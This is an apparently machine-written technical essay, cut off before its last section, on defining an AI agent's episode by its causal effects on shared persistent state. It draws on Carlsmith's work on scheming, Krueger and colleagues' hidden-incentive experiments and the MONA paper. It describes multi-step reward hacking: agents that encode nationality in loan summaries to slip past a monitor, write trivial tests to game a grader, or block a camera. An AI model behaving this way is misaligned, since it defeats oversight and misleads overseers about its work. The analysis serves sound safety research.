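# Defining an AI agent's episode by its causal footprint in shared persistent state

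## Runs, episodes and state that outlasts them

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, an episode is one self-contained attempt at a task, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, gives the usual definition. An episode ends in a terminal state. A reset to a standard starting state follows (or a fresh draw from a fixed distribution of starting states), and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. At each step t the agent tries to maximize its return, the sum of the rewards up to the final step T:

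G(t) = R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(T)

This suits a chess program well, but it is a worse fit for a language-model agent that edits files, databases and documents that other agents will open next week. Such an agent may stop after ten minutes while its edits affect other work for months. One response is to bound the episode by the agent's causal footprint instead of by time. The footprint is the set of later variables that the agent's action changes relative to a baseline, which is the alternative action used for comparison. Textbooks do not define episodes this way, and whether the definition is a good one depends on some distinctions that the word "episode" normally obscures.

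### Runs, contexts and resets

A run is one execution of an agent, from its starting prompt to its stop. *TVCACHE* (2026), which presents a cache for training language-model agents, describes a typical run. The model alternates between writing reasoning text and calling tools. The tools work inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that holds whatever the run can alter, such as a database instance or a container with a terminal. The run ends when the model produces a stop marker or reaches a maximum length. A reward function then scores the run, and once every run in the batch has finished, the training algorithm uses the scores to update the model's parameters.

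During a run, the model works from its context, which is the text it can read: the prompt, its own earlier output and the replies from its tools. The context disappears when the run ends. *Belayer* (2026), a paper on recovering agent training after a crash, treats the state of a half-finished run as a triple of logged context, file system and runtime state, because tool calls change files and processes, and what the agent then observes shapes its later actions and rewards. Restoring only the transcript would leave the agent with a record of edits that are missing from the files. Files, databases or documents that outlast the run and can be read by other runs are shared persistent state.

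A reset restores the environment to a fixed starting state between runs. *Leave no Trace* (2017), which concerns robots that learn to undo their own actions, gives an exact test of a reset. When the reset is executed from any state, the distribution over final states must match the initial-state distribution. If a reset passes this test, the next run's starting state has the same distribution whatever the last run left behind, so the last run cannot affect the next one through the environment.

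Under a reset like that, three boundaries fall in the same place. The run stops, its context disappears, and its influence on the environment ends, so nobody has to say which of these makes it an episode. The textbook chapter notes the mathematical convenience: in an episodic task each action affects only the finite number of rewards still to come in that episode. (One channel stays open during training. The parameter updates that follow a run change the model that carries out later runs, and restoring a sandbox does not undo that.)

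Engineers who train agents today put effort into getting this property. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, sets up an environment once, takes a snapshot and restores it for every run, and each run has its sandbox to itself. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, also starts every trial in a fresh sandbox, and it controls network access through a component that the agent cannot modify. *Sandman* (2026) describes a sandbox service in which the trainer waits for the coding agent to stop, extracts its changes as a patch, tests the patch in a separate sandbox and then releases both sandboxes.

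The snapshot must also be clean. At DeepSeek, agents build the environments in which other agents will train, and *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a step that removes leftover build data before packing, so that reference answers do not end up in the image. Without that step, every run would start from the same contaminated state. The reset would pass the *Leave no Trace* test and the runs would be isolated from one another, but they would all be affected by what the snapshot's builder left behind.

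### When the reset is missing or partial

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) treats the reset as an outside intervention that most research takes for granted. When a robot is learning to close a door, somebody ordinarily has to open it again between attempts. Without that help, the robot must learn to open the door so that it can practise closing it. In the paper's formalism, the environment draws its starting state only once, and the agent then continues from whatever state its actions have led to.

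Sharma and colleagues also allow for occasional help. At each step the world follows its normal dynamics with probability 1 − ε and returns to a starting state with probability ε, so a reset arrives about every 1/ε steps. Typical episodic settings reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, which puts ε between 0.01 and 0.001. For a robot that gets help every few hours or days, the interval would be closer to 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. Episodic and non-episodic tasks are therefore ends of one scale, and a task's position on it matters in practice. Standard methods, and even methods designed for learning without resets, struggled on their benchmark and often got stuck in parts of the state space. An agent can also do damage that none of its actions can undo, such as when a robot arm pushes an object out of its own reach.

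Their ε restores the whole world at once. An agent working in an organization's files will often lose its context at the end of every run while the database persists. The three boundaries then no longer coincide. If run 1 has stopped and run 2 starts with a blank context, these are two episodes by the clock and by the context, but run 2 may still open a table that run 1 edited.

Some systems are designed to carry state across the resets that benchmarks impose. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory and state, covers such systems, including Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts procedures from past runs for use in later ones, and WebAtlas, which stores failed interactions with websites to help with future planning. The benchmark *MemoryArena* (2026) makes the dependence between sessions part of the task, since an agent cannot tell what to do in a later session unless it has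 kept track of earlier ones. But according to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), most benchmarks for language models and agents are still confined to short, closed tasks, with no state passing from one query to the next.

In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Alex Ray tentatively predicted that episode boundaries are "weak and permeable" and will probably become obsolete. The memory systems are evidence that the boundaries are permeable. That they will become obsolete looks doubtful for training, at least so far, given how much work the builders of the 2026 sandbox systems put into keeping runs apart. It seems more plausible for deployed agents, which are often useful because of the lasting changes they make.

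### Causal graphs and interventions

To ask how far a run's influence extends, one needs a definition of influence that does not already contain a time limit. Directed causal graphs supply it. Each node is a variable, each arrow leads from a variable to one that it directly affects, and no route along the arrows returns to its starting point. Here is a small one:

```
A1 ──→ R1
 │
 └──→ S ──→ R2
```

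A1 is run 1's action, and R1 is run 1's reward. S is the shared persistent state when run 2 starts, and R2 is run 2's reward. There is no arrow directly from A1 to R2, so any effect of run 1's action on run 2's reward has to pass through S.

Each variable in the graph has a rule that computes it from its parents, plus chance. An intervention replaces one of these rules with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. Setting S to the value s is written do(S = s). In the graph, this deletes the arrows into S and keeps the arrows out of it. Setting A1 can change R1, S and R2, but setting S can change only R2, because an intervention affects only variables downstream of it. An arrow makes an effect possible but doesn't guarantee it. For example, run 2 may never open the file that run 1 edited.

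Setting a variable differs from observing it. Suppose that on busy days run 1 skips its database upkeep and run 2 receives harder requests. In the logs, run 2 will do badly after skipped upkeep, even if it never reads the database. If an experimenter sets run 1's action regardless of how busy the day is, the action no longer depends on the workload, and any average difference that remains in R2 comes from the action.

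In these terms, resetting the environment is an intervention on S. It sets S to a starting value and deletes the arrow from A1, which breaks the only path from A1 to R2. Clearing the context leaves that arrow in place.

### Carlsmith's two concepts of an episode

Training sets its own boundary, because only some consequences of an action ever feed back into the model. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether AI systems might behave well in training as a way of gaining power later. Carlsmith needed to say which goals extend "beyond the episode", and found that "episode" had two meanings.

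The intuitive episode is whatever natural-seeming stretch of time a designer chooses to call an episode, with reward given at the end. For a chess system it might be a game, and for a chatbot a conversation with a user. Even textbook cases leave some freedom. The Sutton and Barto chapter describes a cart that balances a pole, with the pole set upright again after each fall, and one can treat each attempt as an episode or the whole history as a single continuing task. Carlsmith lists what makes such a choice feel safe: the reward comes at the end of the unit, or the environment resets between units, or actions in one unit have no obvious way of affecting outcomes in another. When runs share persistent state, the environment does not reset between them and actions in one run can affect outcomes in another, so only the timing of the reward is left to justify the label.

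The incentivized episode depends on the training process instead. It is roughly the span after an action over which training actively penalizes the model for failing to optimize. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, this span can be at most six months, because no update can respond to later events, and it may be far shorter. In Carlsmith's example, a model earns reward for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. Training would not penalize it for ignoring every coin after that. The model might still end up with the goal of collecting coins for all time, which Carlsmith would call a beyond-episode goal.

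Carlsmith restricts the incentivized episode to what he calls "causal sensitivity". A consequence falls within the episode only if it first happens and then influences the update by ordinary causation. Suppose the model acts at time 1, coins arrive at time 5, and the update at time 6 depends on how many arrived. The coins' arrival then falls within the episode. If a supervisor instead accurately predicts the coins at time 2 and updates the model at time 3 based on that prediction, their arrival falls outside it, even though a perfect prediction could produce an identical update.

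The two episodes need not match, and experiments with simple learners have produced mismatches. Shared state also means that "sensitive" must be defined more carefully. In the graph above, R2 depends on S and S depends on A1, so an update based on R2 is causally sensitive to what run 1 did. But that doesn't mean training gives run 1 an incentive to help run 2, because the update may reinforce only run 2's choices. This case needs the stricter condition in Carlsmith's account of long episodes, which is that the update must punish the model for ignoring the consequences when it chose. For two runs, this means that run 2's result must affect the update on run 1's choice.

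In a comment on Carlsmith's LessWrong post of this material, a reader objects that the incentivized episode is a confused concept. The reader argues that, by definition, we know only that consequences after the end of training exert no pressure, and that we would have to find out whether the span is any shorter. We also know which events do the incentivizing, so the reader prefers the name "incentivizing episode", and those events may incentivize many things, including concern for what lies outside them. Designers could reward behaviour that indicates concern for what happens after any chosen date or, with superb tools for reading a model's internals, reward the internal patterns that amount to such concern. They would be training for that concern on purpose, while the definition implied that they applied no direct pressure towards it. The reader thinks directness is mostly a feature of how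 we describe the situation. Someone who keeps x small also keeps x² small, whichever of the two they control directly, and the reader thinks what matters is how robust the correlation is.

Much of this succeeds. Carlsmith discusses a company that gives a model short-term rewards for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit. If the oversight is good enough, the model may earn the most reward by actually pursuing long-term profit, and Carlsmith grants that it is then more natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards the long-term goal. So "training does not directly pressure the model to have beyond-episode goals" cannot be true by definition. The definition guarantees only that no training update depends on whether the later profits actually arrive.

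An intervention suggests that the narrower claim is worth having. If we set the company's profit in year three to zero by hand and leave the supervisor's year-one forecast as it was, the updates from year one do not change, whereas they would change in a training process that waits three years and bases reward on actual results. An experimenter could therefore in principle tell the two processes apart, even where a perfect forecaster would make them produce the same model. Real forecasters are also imperfect. Carlsmith points out that a supervisor may correctly expect the company to succeed but miss harmful side effects that a reward based on the real outcome could reflect. The comparison with x and x² assumes an exact link, which forecasts and results do not have. The reader's own emphasis on robustness allows for this.

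The concept therefore still explains which consequences affect the updates, but it does not establish which goals the model acquires. Carlsmith largely agrees with the complaint that nobody can identify the shorter span from the definition alone. He warns against assuming that one knows it, and recommends looking closely at the training process and running experiments.

### The database example

To illustrate the choice of boundary, suppose run 1 has to write a report. It may also rebuild a disorganized shared database table, which takes effort away from the report. Run 2 later depends on that table.

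| Run 1's action | Run 1's reward | Run 2's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: writes the report only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Rebuild: writes the report and rebuilds the table | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

Rebuilding lowers run 1's reward by 0.1 and raises run 2's by 0.4. If the agent in run 1 gives run 2's reward a weight of w and its own a weight of 1, rebuilding is better when 0.7 + 0.9w exceeds 0.8 + 0.5w, that is, when w is above 0.25. A myopic agent, one that optimizes only for reward within its own episode, has w = 0 if its episode is the run, so it leaves the table alone. A reset would remove the dilemma. If somebody restores the old table before run 2 starts, run 2 earns 0.5 either way, so the plain action gives a higher reward in run 1 and a higher total, 1.3 against 1.2.

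Without the reset, the case has two variants with the same rewards. In variant A, the agent in run 2 reads the table and decides what to do. In variant B, a nightly script turns the table into the output that determines run 2's score, and no agent decides anything.

```
Variant A:   A1 ──→ table ──→ run 2's decision ──→ R2
Variant B:   A1 ──→ table ──→ script's output ──→ R2
```

In both variants, A1 also has an arrow to R1, and intervening on A1 raises R2 from 0.5 to 0.9. But in variant A the effect passes through another agent's choice. Run 2 might reject the rebuilt table or fetch its data elsewhere, while the script can do neither.

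By the time run 2 starts, run 1 has stopped and its context is gone, so a designer would naturally call run 1 a finished episode. But run 1's action changed run 2's reward four times as much as it changed run 1's own. Do the table and run 2's result belong to run 1's episode?

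## When training rewards a run for what it leaves behind

In training, whether the rebuilt table belongs to run 1's episode depends on a loop of four steps. Run 1 writes to the database, run 2 reads what run 1 wrote, and run 2's reward changes as a result. The training algorithm then updates the model, which may or may not make the earlier write more likely. An experimenter can check the first three steps by setting run 1's action and watching run 2. The fourth depends on how the algorithm assigns credit.

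### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes small experiments on this loop. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, or by changing its readership until the clicks are easier to predict. Such a shift can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

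An incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would increase performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it shows the behaviour. A learner can fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little capacity or training, or because of bad luck.

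In the database example, rebuilding the table lowers run 1's reward by 0.1 and raises the total reward over both runs by 0.3. If performance means the total, there is an incentive to rebuild, though an algorithm that updates each run only on its own reward may hide it. Krueger and colleagues point out that hiding an incentive does not forbid the behaviour, so run 1 might still rebuild the table. Hiding an incentive also does not create the opposite one. For example, a recommender with no incentive to change people's preferences does not necessarily have an incentive to preserve them.

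### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated. Krueger and colleagues made an agent play against its own previous move. That move is about the smallest piece of persistent state there could be, a single bit that one step writes and the next inherits. The rewards are:

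| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. Always cooperating earns 0 per step, while always defecting earns −1/2. The agent cannot see its previous move. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the agent was supposed to count only the current step's reward and therefore defect. An algorithm fails this test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

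The baseline was REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that samples an action and then adjusts the model's parameters to make that action more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. Models trained this way almost always learned to defect.

Carlsmith discusses a similar case, in which each day's agent either takes +1 for itself or gives +10 to the next day's agent. He also expects ordinary policy gradients to teach the agent to defect by taking the +1, but he isn't sure. An agent that receives the +10 gets much more reward than expected, so training might reinforce whatever policy leads to such days.

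For plain REINFORCE, some algebra settles this. Let p be the probability of cooperating. With the usual logistic parameterization, a sampled cooperation pushes the agent towards cooperating by (1 − p) times the reward, and a sampled defection pushes it away by p times the reward. An inherited bonus of 1 arrives whichever action the agent now takes, so its expected push is

p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0

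If p is 0.9, the agent cooperates nine times in ten and the bonus adds a push of 0.1 each time. It defects once in ten and the bonus adds a push of 0.9 the other way. The two average out. What remains is the cost of cooperating, an expected push of −p(1 − p)/2, which always points towards defection. So Carlsmith is right that a good day can reinforce cooperation in a single update, but it reinforces defection just as much on average. (Algorithms that modify this update may not preserve the exact cancellation.)

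### How supposedly myopic learners came to cooperate

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training as an outer loop, a second process that selects among whole learners. It runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their parameters, and randomly perturbs settings such as the learning rate. They ranked learners by their reward on the last step of each interval. The reward function had not changed and every learner still had a discount of 0, yet large populations with short intervals often cooperated.

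One reason is that selection covers a longer stretch of time than the learner's own updates. REINFORCE in effect compares two actions from the same inherited state, while selection compares learners in the states their own earlier actions produced. By the last step of an interval, a learner that has been cooperating earns 0 and one that has been defecting earns −1/2. To isolate the effect of the longer time span, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximized the summed reward of the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was above 1.

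Population-based training produced cooperation even at T = 1, where a longer horizon can't explain it. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's policy and the state it inherits. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to earn more. They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 1/2, and selection replaces a cooperator with a copy of it. The new defector still inherits cooperation, so it earns 1/2, while the original defector inherits its own defection and earns −1/2. If we extend the example by one round using the reward table, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators still earn 0, so selection begins to replace defectors with cooperators.

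The same correlation affected Q-learning without any outer loop. The algorithm estimates the reward for each action, here by averaging past rewards. The agent took the action with the higher estimate, except that it explored at random 10% of the time. If both inherited states were equally common, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2, and the agent would defect. But an agent that mostly cooperates mostly inherits cooperation, so when it tries defecting, it usually gets 1/2 and its estimate for defection rises. Once that estimate is higher, the agent defects several times in a row, inherits its own defections and gets −1/2, and the estimate falls again. The agent can therefore keep returning to cooperation, with the two estimates close together.

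In the main experiment, 3 of 5 runs settled at about 80–90% cooperation. Carlsmith reprints plots of five agents, only two of which cooperate, but he credits the plots to the paper's larger set of 30 runs, so they probably show different runs. In that larger set, which includes the main experiment's five runs, 10 of the 30 failed the test, so a third is the better estimate of the failure rate. The estimated values of cooperating and defecting were both around −0.07 in the cooperating runs. In the rest, they were about −0.45 for defection and −0.92 for cooperation. Failures persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, although they did not prove that cooperation lasts indefinitely.

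In these failures, the experimenters had given the agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and earning −1/2, and had started it in the cooperative state. Without an initialization of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. The Q-learning result is therefore evidence that a discount of 0 can fail to produce myopia, but only weak evidence of how often it does so in practice.

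Population-based training also failed a test with no explicit actions or rewards. A model had to predict two random numbers, both with mean 0, so the best prediction was 0 for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed the variance of the other on the next step. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent learned to predict 0. With the outer loop and a large population, the learners often made the worse prediction, which made the next step easier.

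An outer loop doesn't have to look like a training algorithm. If a company runs several versions of an agent, each with its own lasting database, and keeps whichever version is scoring best at the end of the month, it selects for versions that leave their databases in good shape, even if it trained every one of them in isolated runs. Carlsmith gives the example of 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, after which the developer keeps the one that did best in the final game. He adds that such loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, and he thinks researchers' habit of keeping the algorithms that work best is a weak enough loop to ignore.

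### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. N learners work in N copies of the environment and rotate through them in a fixed order. A learner takes one action, receives its reward and moves on, so any later benefit of that action goes to the next learner to arrive. If N is larger than T, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round of selection. Cooperating then raises a rival's relative standing instead of the learner's own.

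In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the baseline. No Q-learning agent ended up mostly cooperating. In the worst case, a population of 10 with selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It did not work in a simulated news service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Showing an article to a user increased that user type's interest in similar articles. A user type's loyalty to the service also rose or fell with its interest in the top article. Some shift was therefore bound to happen, and the question was whether an outer loop would increase it. Over 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster, and the interests changed more overall. At the same accuracy it caused more shift than ordinary training only once accuracy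 passed 60%, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the users' malleability. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift under population-based training, and without the outer loop it mainly got in the way of learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this environment, because the copies drift apart and a recommender that has adapted to one audience must suddenly serve another. (A later rerun of the experiment changed the objective instead.)

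The way context swapping works suggests two further difficulties for agents that share a database. The method assumes that the copies do not influence one another, but a production database usually has only one live copy. It also assumes that one learner does not gain from another's reward. If every run uses the same model weights and the trainer adds the runs' rewards together, rotating the runs gives the benefit to another instance of the same model, so the incentive remains.

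### When policy gradients credit the table rebuild

For the database example, one can derive the answer from the policy-gradient update. Run 1 rebuilds the table with probability p. The expected push towards rebuilding is p(1 − p) times the difference that rebuilding makes to whatever reward the algorithm credits to run 1's choice. Only that difference varies with the training arrangement:

| Training arrangement | Credited if plain | Credited if rebuild | Difference |
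|---|---|---|---|
| Separate snapshots, own reward | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| One live database, own reward | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| One live database, pooled rewards | 1.3 | 1.6 | +0.3 |
| One live database, run 2's reward added later with weight w | 0.8 + 0.5w | 0.7 + 0.9w | 0.4w − 0.1 |

Systems such as Rufus-Air and LEGO-RL use separate snapshots. Run 2 therefore never gets the rebuilt table, so training discourages the rebuild. Pooling the rewards would not change this, because the plain action would still have the higher total. However, the snapshot has to cover everything that later runs read. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that some harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, let the model store notes that persist across runs and re-enter its context. Restoring the sandbox leaves these notes in place unless the trainer resets them too.

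With one live database, run 2 benefits from the rebuild, but the higher reward reinforces only run 2's actions, not run 1's decision to tidy the table. If the same model acts in both runs and cannot tell whether an earlier run has already helped it, the situation is the prisoner's dilemma again, and the inherited benefit cancels out for the same reason.

The cancellation fails for algorithms that compare each run with a group of runs on the same task, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Suppose four runs work at the same time, and one rebuilds the table while the other three don't. In separate sandboxes the rewards are 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, so the rebuilding run scores 0.075 below the group mean. In one live database, the other three may benefit from the new table before they finish. If each of them rises to 0.9, the rebuilding run scores 0.15 below the mean, so sharing the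 state doubles the penalty for helping. Harmful edits can be rewarded in the same way. If all four runs would have earned 0.8 and one run's edit cuts the other three to 0.6, that run scores 0.15 above the mean without doing its own task any better. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unbiased only if the run's own action does not affect the baseline, and in these examples the action shifts the group mean by changing the other runs' rewards.

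Pooling the rewards in a live database, or waiting for run 2's result before updating run 1's choice, credits the rebuild for its effect on run 2. This reveals the incentive to rebuild and places run 2's result within the incentivized episode of run 1's choice. A trainer might do this deliberately, such as by treating several dependent sessions as one task with a single reward at the end. If the reward arrives later with weight w, the break-even weight is again 0.25, but it falls quickly as more runs use the table. If ten later runs each gain 0.4, a weight just over 0.025 is enough to favor rebuilding.

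All of this holds whether or not another agent makes a decision in between. Variant B, the one with the nightly script, has no second agent, so the trainer credits the score either to run 1 or to nobody. In variant A, the trainer can easily leave run 1 out without noticing, since run 2 has actions of its own to reinforce.

### MONA

Pooled rewards encourage more than useful maintenance. They encourage any edit that raises run 2's score, including one that fools run 2's grader. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep later rewards out of the update and put an overseer's judgement in their place. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In state s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

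immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how far the action improves future prospects. The estimate must not depend on observing what the action actually led to.

When training language models with MONA, Farquhar and colleagues collect complete rollouts as usual, then split them into single-step sub-episodes before computing the update. The environment does not reset between sub-episodes, so the model still sees everything it did in earlier steps, but rewards from later steps no longer affect the update on earlier ones. MONA thus moves the boundary of the incentivized episode without interrupting the work.

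The target is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward for an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. One experiment closely resembles two runs that share a document. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. The task is designed so that the correct decision matches nationality every time and the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. With a reward of +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

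Agents under ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded that 0.4 limit while hardly ever triggering the monitor. They had learned to describe the same finances more positively or more negatively depending on the applicant's nationality. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in the application, these agents' scores fell sharply, so nationality was causing the decisions. MONA agents scored close to the limit, and changing the nationality made little difference to their scores.

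Farquhar and colleagues also gave the summaries from ordinary training to a frozen copy of the original model. Early in training, the summaries worked about as well on the frozen reader as on the trained one, so the writer was exploiting how the model already read such texts. Later, the trained reader did considerably better than the frozen one, apparently because writer and reader had developed a code. For agents with shared files, this suggests that freezing the model that reads the files would block such a code but not the simpler manipulation seen early in training.

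In a second experiment, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness but ignored how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. MONA agents earned less training reward but did better on held-out tests.

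The third experiment used a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. An agent gets a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera first. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, computed rates from the original project's released data. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while the rates under MONA were 0.0% and 99.9%. These figures confirm the published result but are not an independent replication, since Heath did not retrain the agents that produced the data.

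In these grid-world results, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. Heath also tried approval from learned classifiers, which are closer to what a real overseer could supply. The best such run showed no hacking, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. Heath thinks the low figure mostly reflects insufficient training, and that may be right, since the run used 1,536 training steps and the original experiments used about a million.

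For the table, approval works like a forecast of run 2's gain. If the overseer expects a gain of f, run 1 does better by rebuilding when 0.7 + f exceeds 0.8, that is, when f exceeds 0.1. The true gain is 0.4, so the overseer needs to foresee only a little over a quarter of it. If run 1 instead inserts something that would raise run 2's score for reasons the overseer does not understand, f is 0 and training does not reward the insertion.

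The protection weakens if the overseer finds f by experiment. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans by passing each summary to a frozen decision-maker and using the resulting reward as approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone. Measuring the rebuilt table's value by testing it on a frozen copy of run 2 would restore the link from the write to the later reward. The paper ranks such arrangements by how much they depend on outcomes. An overseer who asks how the action would fit into the overseer's own plan is among the safest. At the other extreme, an overseer who waits for the real reward and does the usual calculation has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

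MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. If a whole run counts as one step, the agent can hack the reward through anything it does between its prompt and its stop. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. Because an agent trained with MONA forgoes good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems.

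Ordinary reinforcement learning does not always find the multi-step strategy either. In an auction experiment reported only in the paper's appendix, two agents could have earned more by taking turns winning at low prices. They tried several ways of coordinating, which earned them more, but then settled on bidding up to their limits, most likely because of problems with the learning set-up. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this looks like a revealed incentive that the learners did not pursue.

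### What models learn about persistence

Training can also teach a model to act as if its work will or won't survive, even when no reward depends on whether it does. The evidence concerns variables that persist between the turns of one run, and it comes from imitating recorded traces, not reinforcement learning. In *Agents Learn Their Runtime*, May, Salgarkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on two sets of traces from the same tasks. The Python interpreter kept variables between turns in one set and cleared them after every turn in the other. The researchers tested each copy in both kinds of interpreter. The model had to choose the most valuable set of items that fit a capacity limit, and had to call a tool to get each item's properties.

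When models trained with a persistent interpreter ran in one that cleared its variables, about 80% of their attempts hit an error from referring to a deleted variable. When models trained with a clearing interpreter ran in a persistent one, they recomputed values it had kept and used about 3.5 times as many tokens as a model trained with a persistent interpreter. In the first version of the paper, neither mismatch caused a statistically significant drop in solution quality.

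The later version limited the number of tool calls per turn, and under that limit the mismatch substantially lowered solution quality. With a limit of 80 calls, persistently trained models achieved 0.77 of the best possible value in a persistent interpreter and 0.61 in a clearing one. With a limit of 25, the figures were 0.66 and 0.07. The tighter limit interrupted the model halfway through inspecting the items. In a persistent interpreter it carried on from there, but in a clearing one it started over after 84% of the interruptions. May and colleagues then let the variables survive an interruption without telling the model. This eliminated the missing-variable errors after interruptions but recovered only 17% of the lost quality. Telling the model which variables had survived made it start over less often but did not improve its solutions.

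## The footprint as a difference from what would have happened

Run 1 can change what run 2 finds, whether or not anyone is training the model. Run 1's causal footprint is whatever would later have been different if the baseline had replaced its actual action, with everything before that action unchanged.

### Values and probabilities

"Differs" can mean that a variable's value changes or that its probability distribution changes. Suppose run 1 deletes a blank line from a document that run 2 will read. A language model usually draws each word at random from a set of probabilities, and the missing line shifts those probabilities a little. Even with the same random draws, an early word of run 2's answer may change, and every later word depends on it. Under the first meaning, the footprint then includes the exact wording of run 2's answer. But run 2's chance of completing its task may be 50%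 with or without the blank line, and in that case the second meaning excludes run 2's success from the footprint.

Rebuilding the table has the opposite pattern. If the rewards in the database example are chances of success, the rebuild raises run 2's chance from 0.5 to 0.9. If the rebuild also never turns a success into a failure, then with the same luck in both histories, run 2 succeeds either way in 50% of cases and fails either way in 10%. The rebuild changes the result only in the other 40%, although it changes the probability of success in every case.

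Comparing values would require replaying run 2 with the same luck and a different starting table. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that such clean comparisons are rarely possible in realistic settings, because each run follows its own sequence of environment states, decisions and observations. Probabilities are more practical for drawing a boundary, since one can estimate them from repeated runs.

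The comparison also depends on the level at which actions are described. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) argues against comparing agents' actions token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and adds a variable for the high-level meaning of an action. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) estimates what an agent would have reported under a different instruction. It checks these estimates by having GPT-4 pick the one closest in content to the report the agent actually produces under that instruction. For run 2, the equivalent would be to record the claims in its answer and whether the answer passes, but not the phrasing.

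### How large a difference counts

Let a be run 1's actual action and b the baseline. The footprint by distribution is then

F(a, b) = { V : D( P(V | do(A1 = a)), P(V | do(A1 = b)) ) > ε }

V ranges over a chosen list of later variables, D is a distance between two probability distributions, and ε is a threshold. Total variation is one convenient choice for D. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. For a variable whose only outcomes are success and failure, it equals the difference in the chance of success. Compared with only writing the report, rebuilding the table changes run 2's chance of success by 0.4 and run 1's own chance by 0.1.

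The threshold ε sets how small an effect can be and still count. With ε = 0.05, the footprint includes both results. With ε = 0.2, it includes run 2's result but not run 1's own, so a footprint doesn't always contain the whole ordinary episode. An episode defined this way would need a separate rule to keep the run's own reward.

A threshold on each variable also misses effects that are small but widespread. Suppose an edit raises the chance of success in each of twenty later runs from 0.50 to 0.54. With ε = 0.05, none of the twenty results is in the footprint. But if the runs are independent, the distance for the total number of successes is about 0.14, so that total is in the footprint if it is on the list of variables. The footprint therefore depends on which variables the designer lists as well as on ε.

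The formula doesn't determine the right threshold, but designers could choose one based on its consequences. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) does this for a related number, the weight λ on a penalty for departing from a baseline action. Its method adjusts λ during operation, with guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

For persistent memory, *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) defines counterfactual memory regret as the expected increase in later loss when an agent works from an edited memory instead of a clean one. An attacker can search a fixed class of small, plausible edits for the one that does the most harm. In the causal graph, editing the memory is an intervention on the stored state S, not on run 1's action, so the measure leaves out any effect run 1 has by other routes. Unlike F(a, b), regret can be negative. If run 2's loss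 is 1 minus its reward and the old table counts as clean, the rebuilt table has a regret of −0.4.

### Four baselines

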